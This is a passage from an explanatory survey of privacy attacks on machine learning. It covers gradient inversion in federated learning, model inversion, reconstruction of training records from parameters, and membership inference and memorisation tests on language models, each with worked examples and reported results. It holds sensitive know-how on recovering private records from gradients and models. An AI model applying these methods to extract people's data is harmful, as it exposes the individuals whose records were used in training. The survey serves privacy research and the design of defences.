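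Secure aggregation can also be designed to withstand a malicious server. The per-element method's guarantee is meant to hold even if the server sends forged messages and colludes with a limited share of the clients. The guarantee requires a minimum number of honest clients, so it could fail if the server registered enough fake ones.

Adding noise on the client's side requires less trust in the server. A client can clip its gradients and add noise before sending them, so it doesn't need to check that the server adds noise correctly. Clipping limits the length of each record's gradient whatever model the server sent, so an altered model can't make any record's contribution exceed the limit that the noise was designed for. The server could still raise the total ε by selecting the same client repeatedly, but the client can keep its own count and stop taking part.

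If the server is supposed to add the noise, the privacy guarantee depends on the server being semi-honest, because a malicious server could leave the noise out. Collusion matters less than breaking the protocol in this way. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* compares several designs, including one that relies on differential privacy alone. That design gives each client the same guarantee even if the server and all the other clients pool what they know, although the paper still assumes that they follow the protocol.

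Wang and Li write that commonly used differential privacy has proved ineffective against SEER. This is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, whose guarantee holds for every possible model, including a maliciously altered one. Probably either the noise was too weak to give a small ε, or it didn't protect each client's update before the update reached the server. Stronger noise would limit what SEER or any other attack could learn, but would usually make the model less accurate.

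## Reconstructing training data from shared gradients

In federated learning, a semi-honest server receives gradients that clients compute from their own records. Gradient inversion is the attempt to reconstruct those records from the gradients, and for some simple networks it takes only a single division.

### A division that returns the record

A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each number in the record by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more parameter, the bias. For a record x, weights w and bias b, the total is a = w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the loss rises as a rises. Raising one weight slightly raises a by that amount times the corresponding input, while raising the bias raises a by the same amount as the bias. The gradients are therefore

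$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial b}$$

The server doesn't need to know c, because it cancels, but c must not be zero. Balunović and colleagues trace this result to a 2017 paper. If the first layer has 1,000 neurons, its gradient contains up to 1,000 copies of the record, each multiplied by a different number. The same division works on the word-counting model from the first section, where the gradient for each word is its count times an error factor. If the model has a bias, the bias's gradient is the error factor, so the server can divide by it to get the exact counts.

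An exact gradient rules out every record that would have produced a different gradient. Here only the true record is left, so its posterior probability is 1 under any prior that did not already exclude it.

Averaging over several records can make the division give the wrong values. Suppose a client trains on two patients' records. Patient A is 40, has made 3 visits and smokes (coded as 1). Patient B is 60, has made 1 visit and doesn't smoke (coded as 0). For one neuron, c is 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B.

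| | Age | Visits | Smoker | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from A | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient from B | −6 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum divided by its bias entry | 20 | 5 | 2 | |

The division now gives a 20-year-old with 5 visits and an impossible smoking code of 2. (An average would halve every number in the sum but leave the ratios unchanged.)

### Gradient matching as a MAP guess

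Many image networks don't start with a layer of this kind, and a client may add noise to its gradient. In these cases, the attacker can search for a record that would have produced a similar gradient. The attacker usually starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and gradually changes the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the observed one.

Balunović and colleagues showed that three well-known attacks of this kind amount to MAP guesses with different priors and likelihoods. If the client adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, the score of a candidate x, leaving out constants, is

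$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert g - \nabla \ell(\theta; x)\rVert^2 + \log P(x)$$

where g is the observed gradient. The score penalises the squared distance between the two gradients. If all images are equally plausible beforehand, the best guess is the image with the closest gradient, which is what Deep Leakage from Gradients, an attack from 2019, searches for.

| Attack | Prior | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
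| Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019) | All images equally plausible | Gaussian noise |
| Inverting Gradients (2020) | Favours smooth images | Based on the angle between the gradients |
| GradInversion (2021) | Favours smooth images without extreme pixel values that produce typical activity inside the network | Gaussian noise |

The smooth-image prior penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Inverting Gradients measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. Balunović and colleagues note that this measure gives a valid probability distribution only if the gradients have limited length, as they do after clipping.

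The designers of these attacks need not have been thinking of noise. If the client sends an exact gradient, the true likelihood is zero for every image whose gradient doesn't match it perfectly, so a search can't use it to rank near misses. Assuming Gaussian noise anyway makes the likelihood higher for closer matches. The assumed amount of noise doesn't affect the best guess if the prior is uniform, but with any other prior it determines how much weight the prior gets.

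### Testing the right likelihood

If this account is correct, an attack should work best when its likelihood matches the client's defence. Balunović and colleagues tested this on the first 100 training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), attacking one image at a time. The defences added Gaussian or Laplace noise to the gradient. In some tests, they first set a random half of its entries to zero. All the attacks used a prior that favoured smooth images.

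They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. A score of 20 means a typical pixel error of 10 percent of the full brightness range, and each additional 6 decibels roughly halves the error. These are the results for CIFAR-10 before any training:

| Defence | Matched likelihood | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 |
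| Laplace noise | 21.87 | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 |
| Pruning and Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 16.60 | 16.20 | 18.73 |
| Pruning and Laplace noise | 20.54 | 16.25 | 16.13 | 17.40 |

Knowing the defence mattered most when the client pruned the gradient. Suppose one entry of the true image's gradient is 0.5, but the client sets it to zero and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the experiment, and the server receives 0.02. An attack based on squared distance treats 0.02 as a noisy version of 0.5, so this entry alone makes the true image about 100,000 times less likely than an image whose entry is exactly 0.02. The matched likelihood includes the 50% chance that the entry was pruned, so the true image is only about half as likely as the other image.

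The matched attack and squared distance scored almost the same under Gaussian noise alone, as expected from the formula. Absolute distance should likewise tie with the matched attack under Laplace noise, but it scored higher in all four such tests, by 0.02 to 0.70 decibels. This contradicts the paper's statement that the matched attack won in every case except Gaussian noise alone. The gap may come from tuning, because the distance-based attacks could also give the network's layers different weights.

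None of these attacks used an exact posterior. Balunović and colleagues multiplied the log-prior by a weight to compensate for the crude smooth-image prior, and chose the weight whose reconstructions best matched the original images. A real attacker doesn't have those images and would have to tune the weight on others. Even a slightly better prior helped. Adding the constraint that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 to the squared-distance attack improved its MNIST scores after 500 training steps by 0.1 to 0.5 decibels.

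To test the theory without this problem, they generated artificial records of 20 numbers from a known normal distribution and added Laplace noise to the gradients. They ran the attack with each combination of a Gaussian or Laplace prior and a Gaussian or Laplace likelihood. The correct combination, a Gaussian prior with a Laplace likelihood, came significantly closer to the true records than the other three.

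Balunović and colleagues also examined three defences without a strong mathematical guarantee. Soteria alters the gradient of one layer, ATS trains on heavily edited images, and PRECODE adds a random step inside the network. All three had withstood earlier attacks, but with attacks adapted to each defence, the team recovered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly early in training. Against ATS, the quality of the recovered images began to fall after about 10 training steps, and by 50 steps the attack was no longer reliable. A defence tested only on a finished network can therefore look much safer than it is, since clients also send gradients at the start of training.

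### Larger batches

Those experiments used small networks and one image at a time. By late 2026, passive attacks could recover much more data in some settings. With an exact gradient from one training step, a server can recover nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs if the network has a suitable first layer. It can also use such a gradient from a language model to recover most of the words in a batch of several texts. But in tests on several modern image classifiers, gradient matching failed even for a single photograph.

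Gradient matching tends to get worse as batches grow, and *ARES* (2026) puts the method's usual limit for a passive server at fewer than 64 images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get past this limit by going back to the division. They study networks whose first-layer neurons switch off when their total is negative. A neuron that is off for a record contributes nothing to that record's gradient, so if only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, the division recovers that record exactly.

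In the example of the two patients, suppose another neuron responds only to Patient A. The server recovers A's record from that neuron and calculates A's contribution to the other neurons' gradients. Subtracting A's contribution from the sum in the table leaves −6, −0.1, 0 and −0.1. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives 60, 1 and 0, which is Patient B's record. In a large batch, each record the server removes may make others recoverable. The process stops when every remaining active neuron responds to at least two unknown records.

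The server needs a record's label to calculate its contribution, so it tries every possible label and checks which one would have produced the observed bias gradients. A false record that mixes real ones generally fails this check for every label, so the server can tell which recovered records are correct without seeing the originals.

The next table shows the percentage of records that a passive server recovered.

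| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| HARUS (phone motion data) | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| MNIST | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The tests used random starting parameters, so they cover only the beginning of training, although the paper's abstract describes the network as "honestly trained". The network had just two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and each client sent an exact gradient from a single step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave networks that begin with convolutional layers, which are common for images, to future work.

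The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that typical records don't. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before stalling, and the earliest ones were visibly darker and less typical than the rest. A low average recovery rate may therefore understate the risk to someone whose record is unusual.

Secure aggregation should make this attack much harder. If ten clients with 60 images each take one step and the server sees only their average gradient, that gradient is the same as one from a single batch of 600. At that size, the attack recovered 1.9 percent of the ImageNet photographs in a batch, or about 11 of 600.

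### Text from language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. The gradient of an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, is a sum with one term for each token in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, then under mild conditions the attacker can use the gradient to find the span of their vectors. The attacker can then check whether the vector for each token in the vocabulary lies in that span. Tokens that were not in the batch are unlikely to pass, so this can narrow the candidates quickly. But as the number of tokens in the batch approaches d, nearly every candidate passes and the test stops being useful.

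DAGER, an earlier attack, tests only whether each candidate fits or not. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far each candidate is from fitting, which works better when the gradient is noisy. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, regardless of order.

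| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero at every noise level. Someone who tested a defence only against DAGER would have concluded that even the lowest noise level gave complete protection. However, the scores near 20 may not mean much, since unrelated passages often share common words.

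Clients could probably also add more noise than this, because in a separate test the model's accuracy dropped noticeably only with noise above 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. The experiments did not include clipping, so their noise levels don't correspond to any particular ε.

The attacker uses the prior to choose where the search starts. Kalikman and colleagues drew starting vectors from a normal distribution fitted to public text, with a separate distribution for each position in a passage. With four texts and a noise level of 0.00005, this gave a ROUGE-1 score of 54.9. Ignoring position lowered the score to 46.0, and choosing each number in the vector independently lowered it to 24.3. Both the private passages and the public text came from Wikipedia, but using film reviews as the public text gave almost the same score, 55.4, so the attacker didn't need text on similar subjects.

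Other attacks use a language model as the prior. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the FILM attack looks for the text with the highest overall probability under GPT-2. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, combine such a prior with evidence from the gradient. Their attack first narrows the vocabulary, then builds plausible sentences, and then selects a small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient.

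Li and Li tested the attack on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. With eight reviews in a batch, the attack had a ROUGE-1 score of 88, compared with 69 for DAGER. With 16 reviews, it scored 76 on a stricter measure that accounts for word order, compared with 32 for DAGER. It still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. The final selection contributed most to these results, but the language-model prior became more important as batches grew.

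### Several training steps

Clients often take several training steps before replying to the server, as McMahan and colleagues proposed. The update then combines gradients computed at slightly different parameter values, and the server doesn't see the intermediate values. To calculate the likelihood exactly, the attacker would have to simulate every step, using the records in the same order as the client.

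If the parameters barely move, however, the update is close to a sum of ordinary gradients. This may explain why extra steps offered little protection in Li and Li's tests on GPT-2 with film reviews. The attack's ROUGE-1 score was 99.1 after two passes through the client's data and still 95.7 after 20. With ten passes, reducing the step size to a tenth raised the score from about 95 to 99.8.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports a similar result for image networks in which clients train only a small set of added parameters. Each client had 16 CIFAR-10 images and took between two and eight steps. More steps generally make reconstruction harder, but one attack that used a generative model improved as the number of steps increased. Neither experiment shows what happens after long training with large steps, when the parameters move much further.

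### Modern image networks

The least successful attacks are on large image networks. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet. They favoured the attacker by using a single photograph, one training step and a known label. Only the attack on Swin-T recovered a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced that to noise. Attacks on two other networks recovered faint traces of colour, and attacks on the remaining two recovered almost nothing. Attacks also failed on three object detectors, which locate things in pictures, when clients trained them in the normal way.

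Small design choices strongly affected vulnerability. ResNet-18, an older network, was vulnerable when it normalised values before each main calculation but resistant when it did so afterwards. This kind of normalisation depends on the private images, which probably makes them harder to reconstruct from the gradient. When the researchers replaced it with fixed values, the resistant version became vulnerable too.

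To measure how much of a reconstruction comes from the prior, they also started the search from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise. This is better prior knowledge than any real attacker would have. In tests on CIFAR-10, Swin-T gave an accurate picture from any starting point, so the information came from the gradient. For three other networks, the result was only about as good as the starting image. These searches improved on the noisy images, but much of the improvement probably came from the smooth-image prior, which removes noise from any picture.

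Valadi and colleagues interpret the failures as a lack of usable information in the gradients. This describes only what gradient matching can extract, so the exact posterior might still be narrow. A gradient with millions of entries could in principle identify one photograph, as the ciphertext in the previous section identified one text file, even if no known search can find that photograph. The tests also used only one target image per setting. The researchers warn that medical applications often use small networks like the vulnerable ones.

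Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' data, and the project did not continue. The pilot used tables of patient data, so we can't judge whether the authority was right from the results of gradient inversion on photographs.

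### Learned image priors

Valadi and colleagues did not test learned priors, which can be much stronger than a preference for smooth images. They cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that reconstructed full-size photographs from the gradients of one type of modern network, using a second network already trained on images. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) trains a generative model to turn gradients into images. The attacker can use the model's output directly or as the starting point for Inverting Gradients. High-resolution pictures with complex objects remain harder to reconstruct.

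Diffusion models offer another way to include a prior, because each step nudges a noisy image in the direction that makes it more plausible. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) explains how to adapt this to recover an image x from a measurement r. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x \log P(x \mid r) = \nabla_x \log P(x) + \nabla_x \log P(r \mid x)$$

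The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which makes the image more realistic. The second term makes the image fit the measurement better.

In principle, r could be a client's gradient, but that paper deals with ordinary imaging problems, so its results don't show how well such an attack would work. A convincing picture is also weaker evidence that the attack recovered the training data when the prior is stronger, because the prior term alone can produce a realistic photograph.

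## Inference from finished models

The server in federated learning receives gradients, but most outsiders see only the finished model, after training has mixed the effects of all the records. An attacker can still use the model to infer a missing detail about someone, and sometimes to reconstruct a record or test whether a given record was in the training data.

### Predicting a patient's genes

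In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that use a patient's genes and background to suggest a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They showed that an attacker with such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. They called this model inversion because the attacker works backwards to one of the model's inputs.

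An example with invented numbers shows how such a MAP guess works. Suppose 40 percent of patients carry a gene variant that lowers the dose they need. For a patient of a certain age and weight, the model predicts 26 milligrams a week for a carrier and 38 for a non-carrier. Real doses vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 8. The 40 percent is the prior, and the model supplies the likelihood. Now suppose the attacker learns that the patient takes 24 milligrams a week. At 24, the bell curve centred on 26 is about 4.5 times as high as the one centred on 38, so the odds that the patient carries the variant rise from 2:3 to about 3:1, or 75 percent.

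An attacker without the model does best by guessing that no patient carries the variant, which is right for 60 percent of patients. The MAP guess based on the model and each patient's dose is right for about 78 percent.

The calculation also works for patients who were never in the training data, and researchers disagree about whether such a guess is a leak. According to *Algorithms that remember*, an article on model inversion and data protection law, the attacker's results are more accurate for people in the training data than for others.

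Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could prevent the attack, but only with an unacceptable risk of harming patients through wrong doses. *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, an account from the University of Wisconsin, reports that the dose predictions "suffered terribly" as the researchers added noise. The likely reason is that the attack in the example relies on the same gap between 26 and 38 milligrams that makes the model useful to doctors, so noise that hides the gap from an attacker also hides it from doctors.

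### Solving for a missing record

For linear regression, logistic regression and similar models, Balle and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. The loss for these models normally has a single lowest point. If training reaches it, the gradients of all the records add up to zero there. The target's gradient must therefore be minus the sum of the others:

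$$\nabla \ell(\theta; z) = -\sum_{z' \in u} \nabla \ell(\theta; z')$$

The attacker knows the parameters θ and the other records u, so they can easily compute the right-hand side, which gives the exact gradient for a single record. If the model has an intercept, a constant term that acts like a neuron's bias, the division from the previous section recovers the record from this gradient.

Suppose a company fits a line predicting three employees' bonuses, in thousands, from their years of service, and publishes the line bonus = 0.5 + 0.75 × years. The attacker knows two of the employees. When training minimises squared error, each employee's gradient for the intercept is proportional to the error in their predicted bonus, and their gradient for the slope is proportional to that error times their years of service.

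| Employee | Years | Bonus | Prediction | Error | Error × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | ? | ? | ? | −0.5 | −2 |

The last two columns must each add up to zero, so the third employee's entries are −0.5 and −2. Dividing −2 by −0.5 gives 4 years of service. The line predicts a bonus of 3.5 for 4 years, which is 0.5 too low, so the real bonus is 4.

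The attacker needs no prior for this, and it doesn't matter whether the model overfits (fits its training records much better than new ones). The division fails only if the line passes exactly through the missing point, because the error is then zero.

### Reconstructing images from parameters

The loss of a neural network can have many low points, and training may stop before it reaches any of them, so the attacker can't rely on this equation. If training involves no randomness, the attacker could in principle train a model on the known records plus each candidate image and see which model matches the released one, but there are far too many possible images to try.

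Balle and colleagues trained thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one extra image. They then trained a second network, the reconstructor, to recover the extra image from a shadow model's parameters, and applied it to the released model's parameters. The shadow models stand in for a likelihood that nobody can write down. For handwritten digits (MNIST), they trained the reconstructor to minimise a mix of absolute and squared pixel errors, so its output should be closer to the posterior median or mean than to a MAP estimate. For small photographs (CIFAR-10), they also rewarded realistic images, which made the results sharper.

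They tested the attack on 1,000 target images from each dataset, with a new released model for each target. As a baseline, they used the image closest to the target that the attacker already had. This baseline is demanding because finding that image requires seeing the target. The table gives the average squared pixel error.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
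| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Neurons that switch off for negative totals | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Neurons that switch off made this attack harder, although they helped the attack on large batches of gradients in the previous section. Balle and colleagues suspect that the finished model retains less information about the target here, because the target's gradient was zero for more than 60 percent of the parameters.

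The attacker's side knowledge was the extra images used to train the shadow models. The attack needed about 8,000 of them to beat the baseline on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, but they didn't have to come from the same source as the target. Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, worked almost as well, and with them the attack could still reconstruct a CIFAR-10 image when the training data contained 50,000 others.

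The starting parameters mattered much more. Neural network training usually begins from random values, which the attacker knew in the standard attack. When the attacker did not know them, the reconstructions were worse than the baseline. Even training 5 million shadow models, with 500 different starting points for each of 10,000 images, did not help. An attacker would know the starting point if the developer had adapted a public model, which is common. But the standard attack also assumed that every training step used the whole dataset rather than a random batch, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers labeled only about 40 percent of images correctly. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model's parameters can contain a recoverable training image, but weaker evidence about what a typical attacker could recover.

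On MNIST, Balle and colleagues clipped the gradients and added Gaussian noise, and even a large ε prevented reconstruction with a negligible loss of accuracy. Such values of ε are too large to protect against membership inference by an informed attacker, but the paper also proves a guarantee against reconstruction, called reconstruction robustness. With more noise, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong, because it had little information beyond the prior on what digits look like.

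### What the parameters determine

In the bonus example, an attacker who knew none of the employees could not recover their records, because infinitely many datasets produce the same line. Wynne studies what such an attacker can recover in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025), and points out that researchers tend to blame a failed reconstruction on the attack when the model may not contain the information.

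The paper also covers Bayesian models, whose developers compute a posterior over the parameters and may publish samples from it. (This is separate from the attacker's posterior, which is over the private data.) In a simple case, an analyst wants to estimate the mean of a population from N private numbers. If the population has variance 1 and the analyst's prior for the mean is a standard normal curve, the posterior for the mean is a normal curve with

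$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_n x_n}{N+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

If the published samples have mean 3 and variance 0.25, the attacker can infer that there were three numbers and that they add up to 12. Any other three numbers with that sum would give the same posterior, so even unlimited samples would reveal nothing more. Statisticians call the count and the sum sufficient statistics because they contain everything this model uses from the data.

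For other models, the attacker searches for artificial records z_m with weights w_m that would lead to the same posterior over the parameters. Wynne proves that a perfect match requires

$$\sum_n \nabla_\theta \log P(x_n \mid \theta) = \sum_m w_m \nabla_\theta \log P(z_m \mid \theta)$$

for every θ that the posterior considers possible. The attacker can therefore recover these totals, but can't tell apart two datasets that share them. If the developer publishes only one set of trained parameters, the totals have to match only at that θ, which generally reveals less. A model that uses more features of the data has more totals to match and so exposes more. Larger training sets make reconstruction harder, and how the two effects trade off is an open problem.

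Wynne tested the method on a linear regression that predicts the test scores of 434 young children from their mothers' IQs. The attacker had 1,000 published parameter samples but did not know how the scores were distributed. The search recovered the number of children, and the mean and variance of both the children's and the mothers' scores. It could not recover individual families' scores, because many sets of 434 pairs share the same sufficient statistics.

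An informed attacker could then subtract the scores of the 433 known families from the estimated totals, leaving the scores of the last family. This would work only if the error in the estimated totals were small compared with a single score.

### Membership as a posterior over one bit

Membership inference has only two candidates, so the posterior is a single probability. The posterior odds of membership are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

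Many attacks flag a target when its score passes a threshold. Researchers then report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

Suppose an attack flags 50 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50. The attacker applies it to 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are members. It flags 50 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Of the 149 flagged people, 50 are members, so a flagged person's posterior probability of membership is about 34 percent.

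| Share of candidates who are members | Probability of membership after a flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An attacker who suspects that someone took part in a study might have a similar prior, but one who screens a whole city for members would have a much lower prior, as in the rows further down. These probabilities are also averages over everyone the attack flags, so a target whose score is far above the threshold may have a likelihood ratio much higher than 50.

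### Membership in language-model training data

Attacks on language models usually achieve likelihood ratios far below 50. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models for one study and, for a model with 140 million parameters, examined the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the texts in the pool were members, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by about 2.5. An attacker who initially gave a text a 1 percent probability of being a member would raise that to 2.4 percent.

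Some earlier papers reported better results, but many compared texts published before a model's training cutoff with texts published afterwards. The two groups differ in subject and style, so an attack can tell them apart without detecting membership. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that much of the reported success comes from how researchers built the two groups. The best attack had an AUC of only 68 percent on *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark with more carefully matched groups.

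In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own model was an almost perfect comparison because it had seen the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents.

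Attackers need a reference model for comparison because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes. Banaei and colleagues tried several reference models on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the inserted documents, as a group, were in the training data.

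| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 56.6% | – |
| The model before this stage of training | 60.3% | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 74.5% | 14 |
| The institute's matching model | 76.7% | 13 |

A real attacker would not have the last model. Even with it, the attack flagged only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so a flag multiplied the odds that a document was a member by 3.8. If half of the candidates were members, 79 percent of flagged documents would be members. That share would fall to 17 percent if 5 percent of candidates were members, and to 0.8 percent if 0.2 percent were.

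Evidence about a group of documents is much stronger than evidence about one, because the documents' log-likelihood ratios add up, as they did for repeated answers in randomised response. But the attacker needs well-matched non-members for comparison. Without them, the attacker could easily mistake training on a subject for training on a particular document. arXiv papers that were never in the training data also became more probable under the model, because it had trained on many similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as that of adding a paper itself to the training data.

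Individual documents were sometimes easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source and scored documents against the matching model, they caught 52 percent of the posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. This is about as good as the attack in the base-rate example, although the figure is rough because the threshold depends on only a few documents. Repetition also made detection easier. The attack caught 79 percent of member arXiv papers when the training data contained eight copies of each, though this figure is rough too. By contrast, the effect of documents seen early in this stage of training had shrunk to at most 21 percent of its peak by the end.

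### Memorised or merely predictable

An attacker who wants the text itself can give a language model the beginning of a document and see whether it produces the rest. This can fail even when membership inference succeeds. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members but could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

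When a model reproduces a training text, it may have memorised the text, or the text may have been easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish these cases by running the same test on similar texts that were not in the training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a larger model in the same family, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

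| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate for non-training passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Matches of 10 tokens are about a quarter as common for non-training passages as for training passages, so a study that tested only training passages would overstate memorisation. A 10-token match multiplies the odds of membership by about 4, and a 50-token match by about 18. The figure of 18 is probably too low, because the only 50-token match among the non-training passages turned out to be text that the model had seen.

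Cooper and colleagues also used the exact probability of each continuation, which is more informative than whether it matched. To limit false positives to 1 percent with 5,000 comparison passages, they would count a training passage as memorised only if its continuation scored higher than the 50th-highest comparison passage. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, and after subtracting that rate, they estimated that the model had memorised 2.64 percent of the 50-token continuations and 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. Longer continuations are harder to reproduce but also much harder to guess, so even a fairly low probability can be evidence of memorisation.

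They then tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and compared each with a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. For some books, a passage counted as memorised at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because unseen text of the same length was even less probable. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

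Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule and need no comparison texts. For a passage that begins with p and continues with s, they calculate

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} = \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of the continuation after 5,000 unrelated beginnings. A common name such as "John Doe" may be likely after many beginnings, so the ratio stays low. A high ratio means that the continuation is closely tied to this beginning. In the largest models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that earlier methods would classify as memorised failed this test. About 40 percent of a set of passages that each appeared only once in the training data also failed.

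To check the measure, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of removing the passage. However, training on a passage can make its continuation more likely after other beginnings too, which lowers the ratio and can hide some memorisation. Their threshold also doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, so the 55 to 90 percent figure is less certain than the comparison on Wikipedia.

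*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) goes further and concludes that when the training set is large enough and free of duplicates, all successful extraction comes from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of the passages it treats as unseen are near-copies of training text. The results on books are hard to explain by generalisation alone, since newer books by the same authors scored much lower. But popular novels probably appear in training data many times, in whole or in quotation, so these results are weak evidence about a private email that appears only once.

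## When a changed belief counts as a leak

Cooper and colleagues had to test the model on passages outside its training data to distinguish memorised text from predictable text. Any claim of a leak depends on a comparison like this, and different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release.

### The Dalenius standard

The simplest comparison is between what people know with and without the release. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Data Disclosure*, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a disclosure happens whenever the release lets someone determine a fact about a known person more accurately. In Bayesian terms, a release avoids disclosure only if the attacker's posterior about each individual is no more accurate than the prior.

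Encryption meets a standard similar to Dalenius's. Dwork and Smith (2009) describe trying and failing to prove a comparable result for statistical databases, without knowing of his paper. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard in general.

For example, suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height by itself, but anyone who also has the database can work it out exactly, even if she isn't in the database.

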